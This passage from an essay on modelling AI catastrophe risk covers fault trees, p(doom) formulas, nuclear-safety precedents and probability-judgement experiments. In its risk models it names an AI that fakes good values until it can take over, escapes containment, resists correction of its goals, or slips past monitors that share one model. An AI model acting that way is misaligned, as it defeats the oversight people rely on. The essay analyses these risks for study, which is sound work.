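     ASI gains decisive                   ASI acts unsafely
     strategic advantage                          |
              |                                  AND
             AND                                  |
              |                                   |
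  1. Takeoff to ASI is possible      4. People fail to make its goals safe
  2. People build a seed AI          5. It does not make its own goals safe
  3. Containment fails               6. Nothing deters it
```

All six conditions must hold, but most can come about in several ways, which the tree represents with OR gates. People might build a seed AI by inventing a new design, by emulating a whole human brain on a computer, or by some other method. A new design might be a human-level general AI, a system that is poor at most things but good at AI research, a partial copy of the brain, or something else. Brain emulation has an AND gate beneath it because it requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

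Condition 3 shows how easily a modeller can confuse the two kinds of gate. Barrett and Baum first describe an OR gate, in which containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the finished ASI fails. Their next sentence describes an AND gate, in which the ASI gains its advantage if takeoff happens and the ASI then escapes containment. They must mean the AND gate, since without a takeoff there is no ASI to contain. If each barrier has an independent 50% chance of failing, the OR gate gives a probability of 75% and the AND gate gives 25%.

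Barrett and Baum also add decision nodes, which represent choices people could make, with arrows to the events they might affect. The five choices are setting up review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Review boards have a separate arrow to each kind of seed AI, because they might more easily stop a large brain-copying project than an AI that emerges from the internet. Human enhancement has arrows only to the slow kinds of takeoff, since even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one.

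The top event excludes catastrophes caused by AI short of superintelligence, and those caused by an ASI that did not come from self-improvement. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself. A future in which an ASI rules forever and does no further harm therefore counts as safe in ASI-PATH, though Carlsmith would very probably call it a catastrophe.

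Barrett and Baum reasonably think that a tree without numbers can still show what might happen, where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for and where people could intervene. For example, the AND gates show that preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the top event, but they don't show which of the five choices would reduce the risk most. The lack of numbers also makes it easy to include branches labelled "other", as several parts of the tree do. These branches show that the list may be incomplete, but anyone who quantifies the tree has to estimate how likely the unnamed causes are, which Dung thinks nobody can do.

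### Gates that could be either AND or OR

Barrett and Baum were unsure how measures to give an ASI safe goals would combine, so they marked two gates "AND/OR?". One gate joins four measures that developers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. Any one of these might be enough, or developers might need all four, since safe goals are little use if they change during takeoff. The gate above it joins these built-in measures to those people take during takeoff, and again either set might be enough or people might need both.

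They suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability, much as a modeller might put a range on an uncertain number. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each of the four built-in measures, and the effort during takeoff, has an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance that the ASI ends up with unsafe goals is then:

| | Any one built-in measure is enough | Developers need all four |
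|---|---|---|
| Success at either stage is enough | 3% | 47% |
| People need success at both stages | 53% | 97% |

Someone who thinks the four cases are equally likely gets an average of 50%. That figure combines four incompatible accounts of how safety works, although it looks like ordinary uncertainty about a single event. Better estimates of the separate measures would not show which account is right.

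### Using the tree to locate a disagreement

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) put numbers on the top layers of the tree to compare Nick Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had published criticisms of *Superintelligence*. The paper found that three of their disagreements matched conditions in the tree.

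| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | An AI may fake good values until it is strong enough to take over | It will give itself away before it learns to deceive people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4. People fail to make its goals safe | Giving an AI human values is very hard | It is harder than teaching most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard | 0.9 | 0.4 |
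| 5. It does not make its own goals safe | An AI will protect its existing goals from change | Nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on the same values | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Baum and colleagues based the probabilities on their own reading of Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions. They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1, which gives a risk of 51% on Bostrom's arguments and 10% on Goertzel's. They also weighted the arguments by how convincing they found them, favouring Goertzel on conditions 3 and 4 and Bostrom on condition 5, which gives a risk of 25%.

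The tree shows where the fivefold difference comes from. Switching to Bostrom's answer on condition 3 alone raises Goertzel's 10% only to 12%. Switching on condition 5 alone raises it to 19%, and on condition 4 alone to 22.5%. So on these numbers, the dispute about whether an AI would hide its intentions matters much less than the dispute about how hard it is to give an AI good values. However, this result depends on Baum and colleagues' decision to set the gap on condition 3 at only 10 percentage points, which they made because deception is just one of the things that could defeat containment.

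Equal weights for the two experts give 26%, while the average of 51% and 10% is about 31%, because Baum and colleagues average the experts' estimates for each condition separately. This assumes that an expert who is right on one question is no more likely to be right on the next. They call 25% a likely overestimate because nobody may ever build a seed AI. They also say they chose their numbers with little effort, and that if even one should have been very low, the figure could be too high by orders of magnitude. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one ASI. Three independent ones with a 25% risk each would give a 58% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Baum and colleagues leave the case of several launches to future work.

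They also discuss an influence that the original diagrams lack. In ASI-PATH, the only arrow from confinement leads to the event in which the ASI escapes. But an AI cut off from people may also have less opportunity to learn human values, so strong confinement could make condition 3 less likely and condition 4 more likely. Goertzel's figures are 0.5 for condition 3 and 0.4 for condition 4, which multiply to 0.20. If confinement lowers condition 3 to 0.4 but raises condition 4 above 0.5, the risk increases. Barrett and Baum had warned that their arrows were only a selection, but a reader who relied on the diagram would have concluded that confinement can only help.

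### What a second route does to a formula

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a formula with two routes to "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some chosen period.
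- p2 is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p3 is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing.
- p4 is the probability that, if its goals were good at first, it is not "corrigible", meaning that it cannot correct them in the light of new information or keep them sound as it improves itself.

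The second route starts with an AI that has good goals. For example, its operations might release a pollutant whose dangers become clear only years later, by which time the AI resists any change to its goals. A formula without the second term would imply that every AI with good initial goals is permanently safe.

Growiec and Prettner list several sets of illustrative inputs. They chose them to give totals close to the risk figures of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. The totals with and without the second route are:

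| p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | First route only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25.2% | 47.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77.0% | 84.6% |

The second term multiplies the total by 1 + p4(1 − p3)/p3. It therefore makes little difference to the estimate of a pessimist who expects the first route to be nearly certain after a takeover, but it can double the estimate of someone who is fairly optimistic about alignment. The optimist assigns more probability to futures in which the AI starts out with good goals, which can later go wrong.

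The second term corrects an omission only if the forecaster's estimate of p3 left out AIs that go wrong after a good start. Someone who answered 0.5 may already have included them. Adding the second term would then count the same futures twice, so the forecaster should first reduce p3 to cover only goals that are bad at the time of the takeover.

The formula still has no term for a catastrophe without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and say that the total risk is therefore higher than the formula gives. In the first row of the table, there is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives but does not take over. If those futures carried a 10% risk of doom, the total would rise from 18.8% to about 21%. In the formula, every takeover by an AI with bad goals also ends in doom, which is plausible if doom includes permanent disempowerment.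 Estimating the probability of extinction alone would require another factor for the chance that people survive a takeover, which would lower the result.

### Exhaustive categories and remainder terms

A modeller can guard against missing routes by choosing categories that cover every possible case. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It has five categories, one for unintended killing and four for intended killing, according to whether the intent lay with a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. An event that fits more than one category goes into the first one it matches.

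The probabilities of the five categories must add up to the probability of the top event, and preventing all five would prevent the top event. This is true by definition, but only because "unintentional" covers everything that nobody intended, which makes that category a catch-all. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate it with a story in which robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. A forecaster who judges the category by how likely that story seems will leave out every other kind of accident, and critics cannot see the omission because it is in the forecaster's thinking rather than in the tree.

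Sorting events into the categories also takes judgement. Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people but nearly everyone died, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In their starvation story, machines kill violent protesters "as pests", but Critch and Tsimerman call the event unintentional, presumably because those killings do not cause the famine. Another modeller might put the story under intentional killing by AI. The total risk should stay the same, but a government could reach a different conclusion about which category to worry about. The categories are exhaustive only for this top event, which excludes extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

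Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use an explicit remainder term instead. They define E as any of three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. C is a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

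The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing over decisions until they cannot take them back, without any disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that omitting this term means assuming it is zero. They give no numbers, but if C had a 10% chance and Q were 70%, the first term would be 3%. A last term of 2% would bring the total to 5%.

The equation holds however the causes depend on one another, because C either happens or does not. It does not help to estimate the remainder, and Dung's objection to catch-all categories also applies, though less strongly, since gradual disempowerment gives the forecaster something definite to think about. A modeller who cannot estimate the remainder can still report the first term as a lower bound, provided the numbers in it are right. The remainder term is better for reporting a figure, because readers can see what the figure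 leaves out. A modeller looking for new routes would do better with Critch and Tsimerman's categories, which prompt a search for examples of each kind.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue against multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every route to harm. A person could do great harm with an AI that has almost no autonomy, but multiplying the factors would put that risk near zero. One also cannot simply add up the risks from the routes they discuss, such as misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers, because these can occur together and make one another more likely.

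### The objections to the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had already argued about missing pathways in the 1960s and 1970s. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that a contractor in the mid-1960s put the annual chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, did not believe the estimate and attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safeguards at once.

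The Reactor Safety Study took such failures much more seriously, but its reviewers were still not satisfied. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that no fault tree or event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether the analysts could show that what they had left out contributed little to the risk, and counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

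In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out various safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the staff had lost control of all eleven relief valves. Until they repaired the valves, they used a pump meant for another purpose to keep the reactor supplied with water. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the Reactor Safety Study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

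They also found that common causes could undermine the study's method of choosing accidents. The team could not analyse every sequence of failures, so it set aside those that looked very improbable. But a sequence may look improbable only because the analyst has treated its failures as independent. A fire that causes all of them together can make the sequence much more likely, but the analyst will already have left it out of the model.

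The reviewers disagreed about how much the omissions mattered. Some thought that unidentified accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few signs of accidents that the study had missed. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could be so confident about such a complex machine. The electricity industry's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of less than four at most, and had probably overstated it.

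In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. But two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident the study had identified as more important than people had thought. Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, one of the study's reviewers, as saying some forty years later that it had missed no important accident sequences. Budnitz ran the Commission's research office after the review, so he is not a disinterested judge, but his assessment is good evidence that careful analysts can produce a nearly complete fault tree for a machine they understand.

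The completeness objection is stronger for AI than for reactors, because operating experience limited how much too low the reactor estimate could be. The highest probability of a core melt compatible with the operating record was less than a hundred times the study's estimate, so missing accidents could not have made the true probability much more than a hundred times higher than estimated. Years without a catastrophe from present AI systems do not set a similar limit on the risk from an ASI that nobody has built.

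Common-cause failure is a problem for AI fault trees too. Three monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 would together miss 1 in a million if they failed independently. But if all three run on the same AI model, and that model can't recognize 1 dangerous action in 1,000, they will together miss at least a thousand times as many. Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing with common causes at their source, since the main ones for reactors, such as fires, floods and earthquakes, are mostly known and can be listed. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and the AI itself could be a common cause.

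In ASI-PATH, an ASI with unsafe goals has more reason to escape containment than one with safe goals, so unsafe goals and containment failure are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its goals are unsafe, and that containment fails 80% of the time if they are unsafe and 20% of the time if they are safe. Containment then fails 50% of the time overall. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives a 25% chance that the goals are unsafe and containment fails, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

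The reviewers also objected that the study had probably underrated the ability of trained staff to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry did. This suggests that some of its estimates are too high. A model of AI accidents that unfold over days or weeks could make the same mistake by leaving out how people would respond. The objection applies less to ASI-PATH, where the ASI has already gained enough power to dominate the world before the catastrophe begins.

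Lewis and colleagues advised that regulators with too little data should use the trees to trace how accidents could develop, and should put bounds on what they could not quantify. That advice supports Barrett and Baum's decision to publish a tree without probabilities more than it supports the later figure of 25%. Baum and colleagues themselves say there is more to learn from the details of their analysis than from its numbers.

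## Experiments on how listing and splitting causes changes judged probabilities

While engineers were arguing about what the Reactor Safety Study had left out, the Oregon psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large parts of a fault tree are missing. For the experiment, published in 1978, they chose a familiar top event, a car that won't start.

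### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of a tree of causes accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees without three of the six named branches. All the students read a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The table gives the average answers in per cent.

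| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *Consistent figure for "all other problems"* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

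The last row adds the full-tree shares of the missing branches to the original 7.8%. In the first pruned tree, 39 percentage points should have moved into "all other problems", but only about 6 did. The rest went to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% although the students had no new information about batteries. Deleting the three branches and scaling up the remaining four to total 100% gives 43, 32, 12 and 13, which is almost exactly what the students answered, as if the missing causes did not exist. The group with the second pruned tree did a little better, moving 15 of the 53 missing points into "all other problems".

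Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. They gave "all other problems" 6% on the full tree and 21.5% on the first pruned tree, where 44% would have been consistent. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics added about 40% of the points needed for consistency, while students with the same tree added only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, so the difference may be due to chance.

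Because the answers had to total 100, a missing branch could only shift probability from one cause to another. The total in an AI risk model is not fixed, so a second experiment is more relevant. In it, people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of how often cars fail to start, from all causes together, than people who saw the full tree. An incomplete tree can therefore lower the estimate both by leaving the model with no number for the missing pathways and by making the person looking at it think the top event is less likely.

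The original paper, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012), also reports that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made people think the problem it covered was more important. The number of branches therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail in each.

These results measure consistency rather than accuracy. The 46.8% is inferred from other students' answers, and those students may have been wrong about cars. The two sets of answers can't both be right, so at least one group was mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

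### Why a list seems more probable than its category

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is then

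P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Psychologists call it "unpacking" when someone replaces a category by a list of its components. Unpacking H tends to increase s(H), for two reasons. The list may remind people of components they had overlooked, and it draws their attention to the ones they already knew about.

Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 in someone's mind and "no catastrophe" has 6. The judged risk is 2/8, or 25%. If a list of routes to catastrophe doubles the support for "AI catastrophe" to 4, the judged risk rises to 4/10, or 40%. If instead a list of ways to survive raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 10, the judged risk falls to 2/12, or about 17%. On this theory, a reader who has just worked through the ASI-PATH tree will tend to give a higher risk than one who has just read four survival stories, even if both started with the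 same beliefs.

Tversky, Koehler and two colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995, *Probability Judgment in Medicine*). The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. The long list split it into the three extra diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above", which together got 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors presumably already knew that appendicitis causes this kind of pain, but listing it with the other diagnoses still changed their judgments.

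In a second experiment, 52 doctors at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, but the doctors' average probabilities add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, since the four simply divide up the time the man has left. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that each doctor gave too much weight to the outcome they were shown and too little to those left unspecified.

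An AI risk model would repeat this design if a different specialist estimated the probability of each pathway, such as misuse, accidents or power-seeking, and the model summed the estimates. The total could be much too high even if every specialist were careful. The doctors' total was too high even though they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

When 149 medical students in Toronto read about the same patient, those who judged his chance of surviving the hospital stay said 78% on average, and those who judged his chance of dying there said 21%. These add up to 99%, so the students did not simply overrate whichever outcome they were asked about. Support theory predicts this because, when there are only two possibilities, naming one plainly implies the other. A modeller therefore learns little by checking that "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" add up to 100%, since someone can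 pass that check and still give a very different answer when the catastrophe is presented as a list of causes.

Lists can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to another 148 students and told them that many diagnoses were possible. When sinusitis was the only diagnosis mentioned, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when four more serious conditions were also mentioned.

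### Lists that lower the estimate

Later experiments found that unpacking can also have the opposite effect. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students in Britain and the United States a set of short descriptions. One described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. A second group judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group saw "horses" in place of "tarantulas". All three versions describe the same event.

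Across the seven descriptions analysed, answers to the plain question averaged 56%. Naming a typical example in the question, like the tarantulas, made no real difference (57%), but naming an untypical one, like the horses, lowered the average to 45%. Two further groups spent a minute studying a list of words that included either the typical or the untypical examples, then answered the plain question. Both groups averaged 55%, so the untypical examples lowered the answers only when they were part of the question.

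Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people interpret a category by its typical members. Listing a typical example adds no support, because people already had it in mind. When an untypical example is listed, people seem to average its low support with the rest when they should add it. The paper cites an experiment by other researchers in which people read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. They judged "Linda is a journalist" to be better supported than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second must be at least as probable as the first.

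Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004). Listing typical examples did not change the judged probability, but listing atypical ones lowered it. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives an example from this line of research in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

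In the studies that found a decrease, people gave one number for a whole list. Someone who fills in a fault tree gives a number for each branch, and the total is calculated by adding them, so averaging can't distort that last step. It may distort the estimate where the modeller describes the top event or a catch-all branch by examples. A survey that asks about "human extinction caused by AI-designed insects, a rogue weather satellite or anything else involving AI" could easily get a lower answer than one that asks about "human extinction caused by AI".

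Separately judged probabilities can also add up to less than 100%. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which this happened when people knew little in favour of either of two possibilities. Many people who are asked about AI in 2070 may well be in that position.

### The pull towards equal shares

In their 2005 paper *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe another effect of how the analyst sets out the categories. People tend to give answers that are too close to an equal probability for each category. Fox and Clemen suppose that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every category the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. They call the effect "partition dependence" because the answers depend on how the analyst has partitioned the possibilities.

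The wording of a question alone can change the partition. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and people's estimates tend to move towards 1 in 2. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" is about the same event but suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so estimates tend to move towards 1 in 7.

Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested questions of this kind in 2003. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, list the original results and repeat most of the studies with 603 Americans. In the original, 49% of answers were exactly the equal share when the wording suggested many possibilities, compared with 19% when it suggested two. The effect persisted when participants had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate, participants gave the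 candidate a median chance of 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the many-way wording. The wording also seemed to affect choices. Under the two-way wording, 23% of participants took the riskier of two options, compared with 11% under the many-way wording.

Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful. They found the effect again for the job candidate and for most of the questions people knew almost nothing about, but it was weaker than in 2003. They did not find consistent support for the effect on choices. Partition dependence is therefore probably real, but the original studies are not a reliable guide to its size.

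*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats such a judgement as a weighted mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. With n categories it can be written

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

where p is what the evidence alone would suggest and w is the weight on equal shares. Imagine a forecaster with a w of 0.2, whose evidence suggests a 10% chance of catastrophe. The way the analyst draws the boxes then makes a twofold difference:

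| Boxes that the forecaster fills in | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One for catastrophe, four for kinds of survival | 12% |
| One for catastrophe, one for survival | 18% |
| Four for kinds of catastrophe, one for survival | 24% |

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy has five categories of event in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. If a survey listed these with a sixth option, "none of these", any tendency to give each option an equal probability would pull the total for the five categories towards 83%. The survey's format could therefore raise people's answers even if the researchers neither argued for such a figure nor believed it.

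In a premise chain, by contrast, each premise is a question with two answers, so the ignorance prior at every step is 50%. A bias towards that prior moves the product of n premises towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which Soares suspected was behind Carlsmith's 5%. The experiments on partition dependence give this suspicion some support, but they can't show that the bias affected Carlsmith or anyone else in particular.

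### Judging a chain as a whole

Older experiments make the case against long chains look much weaker. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices supported the hypothesis that people judge the probability of a compound event to be closer to the probabilities of its components than it really is. People therefore overestimated the probability of conjunctions, in which every event has to happen, and underestimated that of disjunctions, in which one is enough.

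If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw seven times, putting the marble back each time, the chance that all seven are red is 48%. A single draw from a bag that is half red is a slightly better bet, at 50%. But a person who doesn't calculate the chances may well prefer the seven draws because 90% is such a high number.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported a more extreme error, in which people sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts because the combined description better resembles what they expect of the case. Each detail added to a story about how an AI takes over can likewise make the story seem more credible, even though it makes the story less likely to be true.

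These findings contradict the idea that people always underestimate the probability of an outcome with many required steps. They do not refute the multiple-stage fallacy, because Yudkowsky argues that forecasters give the separate steps probabilities that are too low. Bar-Hillel's subjects instead overestimated the probability of all the steps occurring together, which a risk model calculates by multiplication. The same person can make both errors, which then bias estimates in opposite directions.

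The next table shows this for ten independent events, assuming that a forecaster who judges them separately moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 50%, as in the example above.

| | Correct answer | Combining the separate answers | Overall impression drifts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must happen, 90% each | 35% | 14% | 90% |
| One is enough, 10% each | 65% | 86% | 10% |

In the first row, the calculation is too low and the impression is probably too high, while the second row shows the reverse. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters had an overall impression higher than the product of their separate answers. Given Bar-Hillel's result, we would expect this gap even if every premise had the right probability, though people who distrust long chains see it as a sign that the product is too low.

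When the second modeller of the blackout split the middle step in two, its probability dropped from 0.60 to 0.49. If the agent really has to pass through both stages, the original 0.60 was the probability of a conjunction, which people tend to overestimate, so the lower figure could be more accurate. When a step can happen in several ways, as when a company's engineers fail to restore power, an undivided judgement is more likely to be too low.

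### What carries over to models of AI risk

The tasks in these experiments were easier than forecasting an AI catastrophe. Anyone with a calculator could check the answers to the compound gambles. Mechanics have seen hundreds of cars that would not start, and doctors can look up how long heart patients live. If people with this experience forget causes that are not listed, AI researchers are unlikely to do better at allowing for causes that nobody has seen. That conclusion is fairly safe, as is the more general one that equally informed people can give different probabilities for the same event when they are given different but fair descriptions of it.

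The wording of the question may make these distortions even larger for AI risk. The students with the car trees estimated how many delays out of 100 had each cause, whereas nearly everyone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 gives a probability, because it happens once or not at all. Tversky and Koehler found that separate judgements overshoot more when people give probabilities than when they give frequencies.

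The sizes of these effects can't be carried over directly to AI risk models. Students should have tripled their estimate for the catch-all branch, but that doesn't justify tripling the estimate in an AI fault tree. The car experiment left out branches that were known to matter, while the unlisted routes to an AI catastrophe might be important or might hardly exist. Most participants also answered quickly and alone, whereas the people who build AI risk models spend months on them, read critics and revise. That ought to reduce the errors, although the reactor team did all this too and its reviewers still criticized its treatment of fire.

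The direction of the bias depends on the format. A tree with missing branches should make the estimate of risk too low. The estimate should be too high if different people judge the branches separately and their answers are added up, or if a form has many boxes for catastrophe and only one for safety. For a long chain of likely steps, people should underestimate the probability when they judge each step and overestimate it when they judge the chain as a whole. A critic who cites "the psychology of probability" against a model therefore has to say which of these formats the model resembles.

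None of these experiments shows whether dividing a question makes the answer more accurate. In the early 1990s, the forecasting researchers Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this for numerical quantities. They compared people's direct estimates with estimates people made by estimating parts and multiplying them. Dividing the problem helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimate worse.

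If the same holds for probabilities, a chain of premises should be most useful for risks around 1 in 100,000, which people have no intuition for, and least useful for risks near 30%. But this extrapolates from quantities with known values. A more direct test would ask some forecasters whole questions and others the same questions in steps, then score both groups once the outcomes were known. Good Judgment's panel forecast Carlsmith's premises both ways, at 0.2% and 1%, but the deadline for the event is 2070. Even then, a single outcome would provide little evidence about which figure was more accurate.

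## Bayesian networks and the dependence between factors

A premise chain can in principle represent any dependence between its steps, but it records only the forecaster's probabilities, not the reasons for them. If a late premise gets 80%, readers cannot tell whether the forecaster thinks that step is likely in itself or thinks that whatever caused the earlier steps will probably cause this one too. In a Bayesian network, the modeller can include the shared cause as a separate factor, with an arrow to every step it affects.

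### A cause shared by several steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an overall probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, they all occur about 3% of the time. Now suppose that all five depend on one condition, such as whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. The condition holds in half of the possible worlds, and there each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other half, each step has a probability of 0.1. Every step still has an overall probability of 0.5, but all five now occur about 30% of the time:

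½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

A chain gives the same answer, about 30%, if the forecaster correctly conditions each step on the earlier ones, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. A forecaster who sees that the steps are related but raises each later probability only to 0.6 gets a total of 6%.

If any one of the five events is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same dependence lowers the risk. Each event has an overall probability of 0.5 in every row of this table.

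| How the five events are related | All five happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Shared cause, as above | 30% | 70% |
| All happen together or not at all | 50% | 50% |
| Some happen only when others do not | as low as 0% | as high as 100% |

Five factors that each have a probability of 0.5 can give any total from 0% to 50% in a conjunctive model, and any total from 50% to 100% in a disjunctive one, depending on how the factors are related. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, destruction requires every survival story to fail, so a cause that weakens all the stories at once raises the estimated risk. In Soares's list, survival requires every item, so a cause that affects all the items lowers the estimated risk.

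### Factors with several parents

A factor's parents are the variables that point to it, and a factor can have several. Carlsmith's premise 4, that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, shows why having several is useful. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants found the premise hard to judge because it covers very different worlds. In some, developers have already deployed well-aligned systems that help with defence. In others, an earlier accident has provoked a strong response, or a dangerous system has appeared too fast for anyone to respond. The forecaster has to estimate the damage in each world and average the answers.

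A network can set out part of this average. In the following invented table, the four combinations are equally likely.

| Aligned systems help with defence | Strong response to an earlier accident | Probability of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.7 |
| No | No | 0.9 |

The average is 65%, Carlsmith's figure for the premise. If an accident happens and governments respond strongly, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability falls to 55%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the damage occurs, the chance that neither protection was in place rises from 25% to 35%. An estimate of premise 5, that the damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity, should therefore assume weaker protections than average. If the two parents also have arrows to premise 5, the calculation makes this adjustment automatically.

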